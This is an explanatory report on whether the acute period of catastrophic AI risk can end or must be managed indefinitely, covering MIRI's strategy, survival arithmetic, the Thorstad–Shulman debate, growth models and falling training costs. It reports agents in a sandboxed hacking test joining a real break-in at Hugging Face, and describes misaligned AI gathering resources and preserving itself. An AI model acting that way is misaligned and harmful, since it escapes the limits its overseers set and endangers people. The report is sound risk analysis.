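# Can the acute period of AI risk end, or must it be managed indefinitely?

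## What the acute risk period is and what would count as its end

In AI safety, the acute risk period is the time during which some actor (a company, a state, a small group, or an AI system acting on its own) could cause an AI catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. "Catastrophe" here means human extinction, or a collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers. People who accept that there is such a period disagree about whether it can end for good, which affects how long a plan for managing the risk must last. Some expect humanity to get through a few dangerous years or decades and reach a world that stays safe. Others expect computing to keep getting cheaper, know-how to spread and institutions to drift from their purpose, so that somebody will have to guard any safe arrangement for as long as there are people.

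### The danger, and some vocabulary

A modern AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. More compute has generally produced more capable models, though better methods (algorithmic progress) keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

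Training a leading model takes buildings full of specialised chips, but the finished weights fit on a few disks. Developers who keep the weights on their own servers can monitor customers and cut off their access, but they can do neither once they publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, copy it, train it further and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

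The classic case that such systems could threaten everyone comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Nate Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, argued that greater ability does not guarantee better aims. A system can reach nearly any aim more easily if it gathers resources and keeps itself running, which puts it in competition with people. Soares expected ability to rise fast once systems became general, because the human brain is nowhere near the limits of hardware. He also expected developers to find it hard to give a system the aims they intend, a problem the field calls alignment. He thought that until someone solves alignment, developers will get equally bad results whether their intentions are good or bad, so the "some actor" in the definition could be well-meaning.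 Deliberate misuse is a separate route to catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue groups to cause one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

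AI in October 2026 does not fit that last description, but it is capable enough to make the question practical. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber-attack ability on its own risk scale. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated for a test of hacking skill, had joined in a real break-in at the company Hugging Face. On prevention, the Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described a voluntary accord between the American president and the companies. A break-in is far from the end of civilisation, and one can reasonably doubt that the acute risk period has begun, but it is harder to identify anything that would reliably stop it from beginning.

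### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "acute risk period" seems to go back to a fundraising post that MIRI (2017) published on 1 December. Soares had not used it in his talk that spring. In between, MIRI had grown more worried about how soon AGI might arrive. Senior staff reported in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that they now thought an early arrival more likely than before, partly because AI research was visibly attracting more money and excitement.

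In the December post, MIRI reasoned backwards from a good future, asking at each step what would most likely have come before it. Nobody can yet say with confidence what the best long-run future looks like, and anyone who rushes to lock in one conception of it will probably make terrible mistakes. A good outcome therefore requires a stable period in which people can improve their judgement and solve the harder parts of alignment. The acute risk period has to end before that stable period can begin, because people make irreversible choices badly under time pressure. Somebody would have to use a "risk-mitigating technology" to end it, and MIRI thought the likeliest way to get one in time was to use an early AGI for a few science and engineering tasks. That AGI should have only the abilities those tasks require, since each additional ability would also have to be aligned. Its makers would need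 a technological lead, tight security and a deep understanding of their own system. MIRI believed that no existing project met these conditions.

Some readers mistook the chain for MIRI's own work plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that it was a guess at how things would go if they went well, and that "minimal" referred to the system's powers, not to how careful its builders would be. MIRI left open what the technology might be. One reader asked in the comments, and guessed whole brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) and the enhancement of human intelligence. The gap matters because the end of the period would be a single event if the technology only had to work once, but an ongoing regime if somebody had to keep running it.

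*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a November 2017 document by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, assumes that the first safe AGI would be far weaker than a true superintelligence and could not defend anyone against one. The AGI's operators would barely manage to run it safely, and only with "a continuing major effort at supervision". They also could not leave other projects under light monitoring, because a single unrestricted superintelligence, built on purpose or by accident, would be fatal. Yudkowsky concluded that a central authority would have to go on watching and keep a veto over every dangerous use of AGI by anybody. He disliked this implication, because if the people holding the veto were wrong about something fundamental, such as whether digital minds deserve rights, they could ruin the whole future while keeping it safe. The idea of ending the acute risk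 period therefore included continued oversight from the start, and Yudkowsky set no date for that oversight to end.

The term has since been used more loosely. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on a discussion site close to MIRI, defines the period as the stretch of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AGI. It ends when humanity is mature, technologically and as a civilisation, and has spread across the stars, so that no single act could destroy everyone. A flawless system of enforcement on Earth would not end the period on that definition, since destruction would still be physically possible, but it would on the narrower definition given at the start, provided it was reliable. I think much of the argument between the two camps over whether the period can end is about whether enforcement could be reliable enough.

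### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the distinction to him but notes that some mentions predate the book. A state risk accumulates for as long as one remains in a certain condition. Someone who lives in a house with bad wiring runs some chance of a fire every year, so the total risk grows over time, which is a reason to fix the wiring soon. Asteroids are the usual example at the scale of humanity, because the chance that one hits grows the longer we wait.

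A step risk comes with moving from one condition to another. Someone who walks across a frozen lake may fall through, but the danger ends at the far shore. Waiting another week before crossing adds no danger in itself, so whether to wait depends on whether the ice is getting thicker. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers the name "transition risk", according to a footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and economists have also adopted that term.

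The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it, and that this was a large part of why he did not welcome fast progress in hardware.

AI is a step risk, meaning a danger faced once in making a transition, only if the first success changes the position of everyone who comes after. If humanity makes the transition once, together, the acute risk period ends when it succeeds. If one careful project succeeds alone, every other project still has to make its own attempt, and a failure by any of them would be fatal for everyone. A long series of step risks, which different people take at times that nobody controls, adds up over the years just as a state risk does,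 where the danger grows with the time spent in a hazardous condition. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky saw no way for a handful of cooperating projects, or even a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars, to prevent somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later".

### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave the hoped-for condition its usual name, existential security. He describes it as a place of safety, where existential risk (the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential) is low and stays low. EA Forum's *Existential security* shortens this to a stable state of negligible existential risk. For Ord, reaching it is the first phase of a strategy for humanity, followed by a "long reflection" in which people work out what future they want, and then by work to achieve that future. Existential security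 resembles MIRI's stable period, but Ord considers every existential danger, while MIRI was mostly thinking of AI. The end of the acute risk period would not by itself bring existential security, since engineered plagues or something not yet invented could still destroy humanity.

Ord divides the work into preserving humanity's potential, by surviving the immediate dangers, and protecting it, by building lasting safeguards against later ones. *What is existential security*, another EA Forum post, quotes long passages from the book that show how demanding the second task is. Ord writes that a risk of 1% a century would be an excellent start, but if it stayed there, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. He therefore asks for a risk that keeps falling, and compares the total to a budget that the generations have to share. The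 post sensibly adds that a constant risk would also do if it were tiny enough and the universe limits how long humanity can last anyway.

Ord thinks a constant amount of work could keep reducing the risk, because better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers help in many later centuries at once. New man-made dangers may also stop appearing if technology reaches a ceiling. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the reason to worry about discoveries made before then. It holds that some discoveries would devastate civilisation by default unless it governed itself far more tightly than it does now. These ideas belong to the "time of perils" view, which describes a once-in-history period during which civilisation either secures stability or perishes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) sets out this view and then tests it with economic models.

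Whether risk "stays low" depends on whether safety can be permanent in the way extinction is. *State space of x-risk trajectories* treats both lasting catastrophe and lasting safety as absorbing states, which a system can enter but never leave. Extinction obviously qualifies. Safety qualifies only if society has, in the model's terms, enough wisdom and coordination to *guarantee* the future. The model assumes such a guarantee is possible, which sceptics who doubt that the acute period can end deny.

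### What "over" can mean

People who say the danger would be over may mean that the risk would be zero, that it would be low enough to live with for good, or that it would stay low without effort. A risk can meet some of these standards and not others. The chance that a giant asteroid ends civilisation in a given century is small but not zero. It was small before anyone had heard of asteroids, and nobody has to do anything to keep it small. Flying on a commercial airline is also very safe, but that is because thousands of people inspect, train and investigate every day, and it would not stay safe for long if they stopped.

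Ord thinks that reducing the risk to zero is impossible and that trying to might well backfire. He claims instead that the risk could become low enough to live with permanently. In his account, people would keep working on the problem at a steady rate indefinitely. Critics who object that "risk never reaches zero" are therefore attacking a view he doesn't hold, and admirers who think he promises an end to the work are also misreading him.

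In this report, an *exit* is a change after which the risk stays very low without exceptional effort. An exit can still require routine work. A city's drinking water, for example, stays clean because people work on it every day, yet nobody thinks the city is in an emergency. An arrangement that is safe only while its leaders are unusually wise or the public is frightened is not an exit. A rough test is whether the arrangement would survive thirty years of mediocre, distracted government. A *settlement* is any lasting arrangement meant to keep the risk low, whether a treaty, a monopoly, a system of defences or enforcement by AI. Some settlements might be exits, while others would hold off the danger only as long as people made an exceptional effort to maintain them.

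### Four candidate end states

Proposals for how the period might end come down to a few pictures of the world afterwards.

- Nobody can build the dangerous system. The chips, the knowledge or the money that it takes are out of everyone's reach, and they stay there.
- Those who could build it are reliably stopped. Many actors have the means, but a treaty, a dominant power or the threat of retaliation halts every attempt in time.
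- Defences make misuse survivable. People do build dangerous systems and some use them badly, but protection against hacking, disease and the rest is good enough to keep the damage within limits from which humanity recovers.
- A trustworthy AI keeps order. AI systems with sound aims watch for dangerous projects and prevent them, so that safety no longer depends on the vigilance of people.

As long as anyone can build the system, some safeguard has to keep working. The clearest example is stopping the people who try to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states respond to any aggressive bid for dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. They model it on nuclear deterrence. Deterrence may well have helped prevent a nuclear war, but after eighty years it still depends on missiles and the crews who operate them.

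Survivable misuse looks more like a true exit, since it doesn't require anyone to catch every offender, but defences do have to keep up. Soares, discussing alignment, made a point about computer security that also applies here. An intelligent attacker can find a dozen flaws, each harmless alone, and chain them together. Defences that would hold against accidents may not hold against someone looking for a way through, especially if that person's AI is better next year than this year.

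An AI that keeps order would relieve people of the burden entirely, which appeals to those who doubt that human institutions can stay alert for centuries. But nearly all the danger would then lie in one step, building the AI. Soares compared building a system smarter than its makers to launching a space probe, which engineers can repair from the ground only if the parts that receive the repairs already work. An AI with sound aims would stay alert indefinitely, but if its aims are slightly off, people will have handed all enforcement to a system they may no longer be able to correct.

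## The arithmetic of a risk that never reaches zero

None of the four end states would bring the risk down to zero. A government could still cheat on a treaty, and an AI built to keep order could still fail. But humanity can have a good chance of surviving indefinitely even if the risk never reaches zero, provided it shrinks fast enough. People who doubt that the acute risk period can end sometimes say that catastrophe is then only a matter of time, but that doesn't follow from the risk lasting forever.

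### How fast the danger has to fall

Divide the future into decades, and let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazard rate in each one, meaning the chance that catastrophe strikes in that decade if it has not struck before. Humanity survives the first N decades with probability

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N).

As N grows, this product approaches either a positive number or zero. If every hazard is below 1, the limit is positive exactly when the hazards of all the decades add up to a finite sum.

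The chance of surviving a decade with hazard h is 1 − h, which is never more than e^(−h), so the chance of surviving every decade is never more than e^(−sum of the hazards). If the sum grows without limit, that chance is zero. If the sum is finite, there is some decade after which the remaining hazards add up to less than a half. The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so people who get past that decade have a better than even chance of never suffering one. The probability of getting that far is also above zero, because it takes a finite number of decades and none of them is certain to be fatal, so the overall chance of survival is above zero.

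Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the same condition for continuous time. Survival is possible only if cumulative risk, the area under a graph of the hazard over time, is finite. If that area is H, the chance of survival is e^(−H). Gan (2026) uses this formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to convert a hazard of 0.01 a month into an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

The table compares a hazard that stays at 1% a decade with two that start at 10%. One of these halves every decade. The other falls as 1/n, where n is the number of the decade, so it is 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and 1% in the tenth.

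| Hazard per decade | Sum of all hazards | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive 1 million years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | no limit | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10%, then halving every decade | 20% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by n in decade n | no limit | 59% | 47% | 30% | 0 |

Under the halving hazard, every decade carries some danger, yet humanity has about a four in five chance of never succumbing. Under the 1/n hazard, people would see steady progress, and over the first thousand years they would be more likely to survive than under the constant 1% hazard. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the chance of having survived falls by about another fifth each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, and loss is eventually certain. A higher starting hazard makes loss likely much sooner. With hazards of 1/2,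 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving N decades is 1/(N + 1), which is about 1% after a thousand years.

"For ever" needs a qualification, since a natural danger will presumably wipe us out eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural dangers out, citing an estimate that puts the risk from them below one in 870,000 a year. It would also be hard to keep halving the hazard. By the twentieth decade it would have to be about one in five million, and no institution has a record that would let anyone check such a figure.

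### Thorstad's result

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) challenges the belief that high existential risk makes it overwhelmingly important to reduce that risk. He uses a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski had worked on earlier, in which each century of human existence has value v and humanity goes extinct in each century with constant probability r.

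Humanity collects v for every century it gets through, so the expected value of the whole future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V = v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because it removes more risk but the future it protects is shorter. The gain can't exceed v, the value of a single century. Lowering this century's risk by a trillionth of its size is worth a trillionth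 of v, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

He then tried to save the high-risk view by changing the assumptions. If the value of each century rises in proportion to time, the gain becomes fv/r. At 20% risk, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is then worth half as much as the present century, while at 0.02% it is worth 500 times as much. Faster growth in value raises all these figures, but raises the low-risk ones proportionally more. Cutting the risk in every future century doesn't help much either. At 20% risk, a one-tenth cut of this kind is worth five-ninths of the present century, and a nine-tenths cut is worth 45 centuries.

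A time of perils does make reducing risk more valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for N centuries and then falls for good to a much lower level. The table gives Thorstad's calculations of the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of human existence.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
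| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Down each column, the value rises as the later risk falls, because a safer world lasts longer. If the perils last only two or five centuries, the value rises about tenfold for each tenfold fall in the later risk. Along each row, it collapses as the perils last longer, because humanity probably won't survive many centuries at 20% risk to reach the safe world. His later paper on the same argument, *High risk, low reward*, compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The one whose danger lasts a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but the one whose danger lasts a year will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

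Someone who thinks the present risk is high and reducing it is astronomically important must also believe that the dangerous period will be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad doubts both. People usually call the present risk high because technology has made new kinds of destruction possible, and future technology will presumably be more powerful, which on the face of it suggests more danger later. He also finds the usual reasons for hope too weak, because risk would have to fall hundreds or thousands of times more than today's trends suggest. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more unified, but several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population. Merging one of them into a world state would multiply the number of people whose safety its government cares about by at most twenty.

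In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing existential risks, but it leaves this possibility unexamined as too complicated to settle there. That is a reasonable limit on scope for most dangers, but it leaves open the main question about AI risk, whether the acute period can end.

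### Shulman's list

Carl Shulman, replying to Thorstad online, thought it quite likely that the extinction rate would approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived that long. In his view, wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap, ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would have the means to survive the nuclear winter. Production would become local and cheap, so a damaged economy could regrow from small pieces, and settlements in space would survive local destruction. AI with sound aims would block AI with bad ones and could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman expected the world to fluctuate until it reached a stable state and then to stay there.

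Most of the list concerns dangers that would leave some people alive, which greatly changes the arithmetic. If ten settlements each have an independent 10% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance that all ten die out in that century is one in ten billion. But if any single person could destroy everyone, and each of ten billion people has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so in a given century, the total risk is about 1% and grows with the population. Local production and colonies help in the first case, but they do much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people wherever they went. Reducing the risk from AI therefore depends almost entirely on the last items on the list, the AI that blocks other AI and the AI police, which Thorstad set aside in a footnote. So Shulman and Thorstad can both be right about the arguments they examined.

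### Danger that comes from a single step

Thorstad's model includes a risk for every century. Critics object that much of the danger people now worry about, particularly from AI, is step risk. If humanity has to cross a dangerous threshold only once, a high risk this century is no reason to expect a high risk in the fiftieth century.

Uncertainty about dates can hide this. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, that nothing else is dangerous, and that nobody knows when it will be built. Say the chance that it is built in the next century is a third, then a quarter for the century after if it has not been built yet, then a fifth, and so on. As estimated today, the risk of catastrophe is about 17% in the next century, 8% in the one after, 5% in the third and still 0.01% in the hundredth. Over all centuries these risks add up to exactly 50%, and if humanity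 survives building superintelligence, it is safe from then on. But a forecaster who looked only at the risk for each century might conclude that the danger lasts for thousands of years.

The danger from nuclear weapons has not passed, though their invention also looked like a threshold. It rises and falls with politics. AI risk could persist in the same way if every later builder has to cross the threshold again. Both sides tend to overlook a middle outcome, in which society holds the risk at around 1% a century but never finds a way to lower it further. People living under that arrangement would feel little danger, but on Ord's figures a steady 1% risk per century leaves humanity only another 100 centuries on average.

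### What a small chance of safety is worth

Thorstad's critics have another reply, which doesn't require showing that an exit is likely. Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to the favourable case in his table, in which two centuries of peril are followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, and a 99% chance to a permanent risk of 20% a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries in the favourable case and a tenth of a century in the other. The expected value is about 1.7 centuries, and 94% of it comes from the favourable case, despite its 1% probability.

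Shulman made a related point about averaging risks, borrowed from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on discount rates. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% a century forever or 0.01% a century forever. The average is about 10%, and a steady 10% would leave humanity less than one chance in 30,000 of lasting 100 centuries. The real chance is almost a half, because the safe world would very probably survive that long and the dangerous one would not. Survivors could be nearly sure they lived in the safe world, so the risk they should expect falls over time even though the risk in each world stays constant. Shulman concluded that Thorstad's argument works only for someone who is more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach a safe and stable condition.

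Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of the right kind of time of perils could give reducing risk astronomical value, but he doubted that the arguments justify even that much. On this hypothesis, risk stayed moderate for ages, rose sharply, and will soon fall almost to nothing and stay there for ever. Few things in nature behave like that, and he would give the hypothesis very little credence before hearing a positive argument for it. A world in which the risk drops ten-thousandfold but occasionally returns to today's level is also worth far less than one in which it never rises again. He pointed out that new destructive technologies and irresponsible leaders will follow today's.

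Thorstad's critics have a fair answer to the objection that a fall in risk would be surprising. Anybody who thinks that the risk was low for most of history and is high now has already accepted one abrupt change. A second change, back down, is not obviously stranger than a risk of one in five that persists for hundreds of centuries. Few familiar dangers persist like that; an infection, for example, usually either kills the patient or passes. Still, Thorstad needs only to doubt that the fall will be quick and very deep, which is a narrower claim than doubting that the risk will ever come down. A small probability also stays small however much value depends on it, so the 1.7 centuries are a reason to work for an exit but not to expect one.

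### Models in which growth buys safety

The best-developed argument that the risk will fall comes from economics. Most people will pay more for safety as they get richer, because they have more to lose and another new car matters less to them. Economists have found that pollution in some places follows an inverted U, called the Kuznets curve, rising while a country industrialises and falling once it can afford to clean up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether existential risk might follow the same path.

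In their December 2024 version, technology, A, grows at a steady rate g. A planner chooses the share x of possible consumption that people enjoy, and the rest is spent on safety or lost to bans on dangerous products. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, so it rises with technology and falls when consumption is held back. They assume that β is greater than α, which means a society could always lower the risk by keeping its old standard of living and spending every gain on protection. If even that did not work, people could survive only by dismantling the economy.

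At first people are poor and the planner gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up some, and the hazard falls. Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is exactly 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and the hazard ends up falling as 1/t, where t is time. As with the 1/n hazard above, that is too slow, and eventual catastrophe is certain. When γ is below 1, the hazard levels off at a positive rate, and catastrophe is again certain. The hazard falls exponentially only when γ is above 1, which gives civilisation a chance of lasting forever. The planner weighs a 1% rise in consumption against a 1% cut in the hazard. When γ is above 1, the benefit of the extra consumption shrinks towards zero while the value of saving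 civilisation stays roughly constant, so ever smaller hazards become worth removing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, choose the other values so that it peaks about 25 years from now, and get a 65% chance that humanity survives from here on. With those values, their formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, which halves it every 170 years or so. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, but the share x of potential output that people are free to consume shrinks by about 1.2% a year towards zero. In the far future, nearly everything the economy could produce goes on safety or stays forbidden. Because the hazard keeps falling only with this increasing effort, the decline hardly counts as an exit by the definition used here.

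Thorstad thinks this kind of model offers one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he still doubts it. *High risk, low reward* objects that consumption drives the danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, whereas people who fear AI and engineered plagues think technology drives it. The paper also objects that protective technology may itself be dangerous. Stopping a large asteroid would require a way to deflect it, and Ord and others worry that military or mining uses would more likely send asteroids towards the Earth. The newer model largely addresses the first objection, since technology raises the hazard directly. It doesn't really address the second, because the planner's safety spending always works.

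Thorstad also objects that real societies don't act like planners. Safety benefits every country, so each would like the others to pay for it, and governments face elections every few years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that faster growth can make things worse if policy is bad enough. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of what happens to technology. Cumulative risk stays finite if technology grows slowly, but faster growth makes it infinite, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

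Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results on speed also depend on the kind of risk. With state risk, faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, while stopping for good eventually leads to catastrophe because the hazard continues at a constant rate forever. With step risk, faster growth may leave the total risk unchanged or increase it, and a complete halt is safest. The December 2025 version of their paper concludes more cautiously that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both prosperity and safety, but growth above it could still be too fast.

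The objection most relevant to AI comes from a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum thread about an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper. The commenter argued that states spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest by a rival, and that this fear can outweigh caution however rich they become. The model leaves this problem out because it assumes a single planner who governs the whole world and so has no rivals. Even if wealth makes every government want a safer world, each may still be unwilling to slow down first.

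## How the falling cost of dangerous AI brings in new actors

Even if every government agreed to slow down, the number of people able to build a dangerous AI would keep growing, because training a model to any given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a smaller company, Mosaic, claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

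### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, collected these figures and built a simple model around them. Money buys operations, and operations buy performance. If a developer spends i dollars, the performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h gives the number of operations the money buys and f_a gives the performance the developer gets out of them. Better chips improve f_h, better methods improve f_a, and so the same money goes further each year.

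As costs fall, more people can afford a given level of AI performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and the biggest spenders benefit from this too.

Suppose a model can help design a pandemic virus once its performance passes some threshold. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training reaches it first. A firm with a few million reaches it some years later, and eventually so does a hobbyist with a few thousand. By then the company's models are far beyond it.

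The delay gives defenders a warning. The company can test for the ability, tell the government, and use its stronger models to prepare, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If everyone has the same methods, the leader uses R times as much compute as another party, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, then the other party reaches that ability ln R / ln g years later. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A party limited to 10^22 FLOP is 8.4 years behind if g is 3, but only 2.2 years behind if g is 60. Leaders have also raised their compute about fivefold a year, which lengthens the warning for as long as they can afford it.

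There may also be no warning. Developers may not notice what their model can do until it is in wide use. They may publish the weights or have them stolen, and then the cost of training no longer limits who can use the model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

Some dangerous abilities may not need a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year. Pilz and colleagues expect similar tools to matter for biological weapons. In fields with a performance ceiling, followers catch up once the leaders reach it. Defence then depends on whether the ability favours the attacker. In biology it may well do so, because a better model might not find a cure for a pathogen that a slightly worse one designed.

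### How fast the price falls

Estimates of how fast hardware performance per dollar improves agree fairly well. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of operations per dollar about every two years for the chips used in AI, which is an increase of about 1.4 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5 times a year over six decades, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 1.3 times a year.

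Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares published estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Three of these estimates differ partly because they count different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a model to predict the next piece of a text with a given error halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate comes from more than 200 model evaluations, fitted to a formula that relates prediction error to the model's size, the amount of training text and the date. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which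 a model learns from text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 sets of test questions to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. At fixed compute, better methods raised the ability of frontier models by 0.297 units a year. Raising compute by a factor of e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore raised ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure, which they could estimate only from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. Using only the newest generation gives a multiplier of about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

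MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. For each of several scores on a widely used index of ability, it fits a trend to the least compute anyone had used to reach that score by each date. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across the scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores is about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

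MIRI's method includes distilled models, which developers train on the output of a stronger model, while Epoch's main estimate leaves them out. Distillation can save a lot of compute: DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability for about 3% of the training compute. Newcomers would be willing to copy existing models, so MIRI's measure is more relevant to who can build a dangerous system. But they can catch up this way only if somebody is ahead. If a treaty stopped the leaders, people would finish distilling the existing models and catch-up would presumably slow. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* made a similar point, that low-compute distillation would make the implications for governance less dire.

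Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the 2025 Epoch estimate, objected that the result came from two models whose makers had used extra compute to make up for poor methods. The author removed both and got 16 and 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the figures were too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and newer "reasoning" models reduce training compute partly by using more compute each time they run. Still, the two disagree much less than the headline numbers suggest. The author predicted that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take a twentieth of the compute, and Shah predicted a thirteenth.

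These gains may also be smaller for people with little compute. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that efficiency improves 10 times a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Better data probably explains part of the gap, and another part may come from methods that help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP, far beyond the scale of those runs, gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times.

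*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found further evidence of limits. It used older models to estimate the best score to expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, and newer models stayed within that limit on four of six tests. In mathematics the limit kept rising. By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers, even though the frontier advanced mainly through more compute. The cost of matching older abilities does seem to fall quickly. For a newcomer copying from a frontier that is still moving, a fair guess is that it falls by a factor of around 10 or 20 a year, and 3 looks too low.

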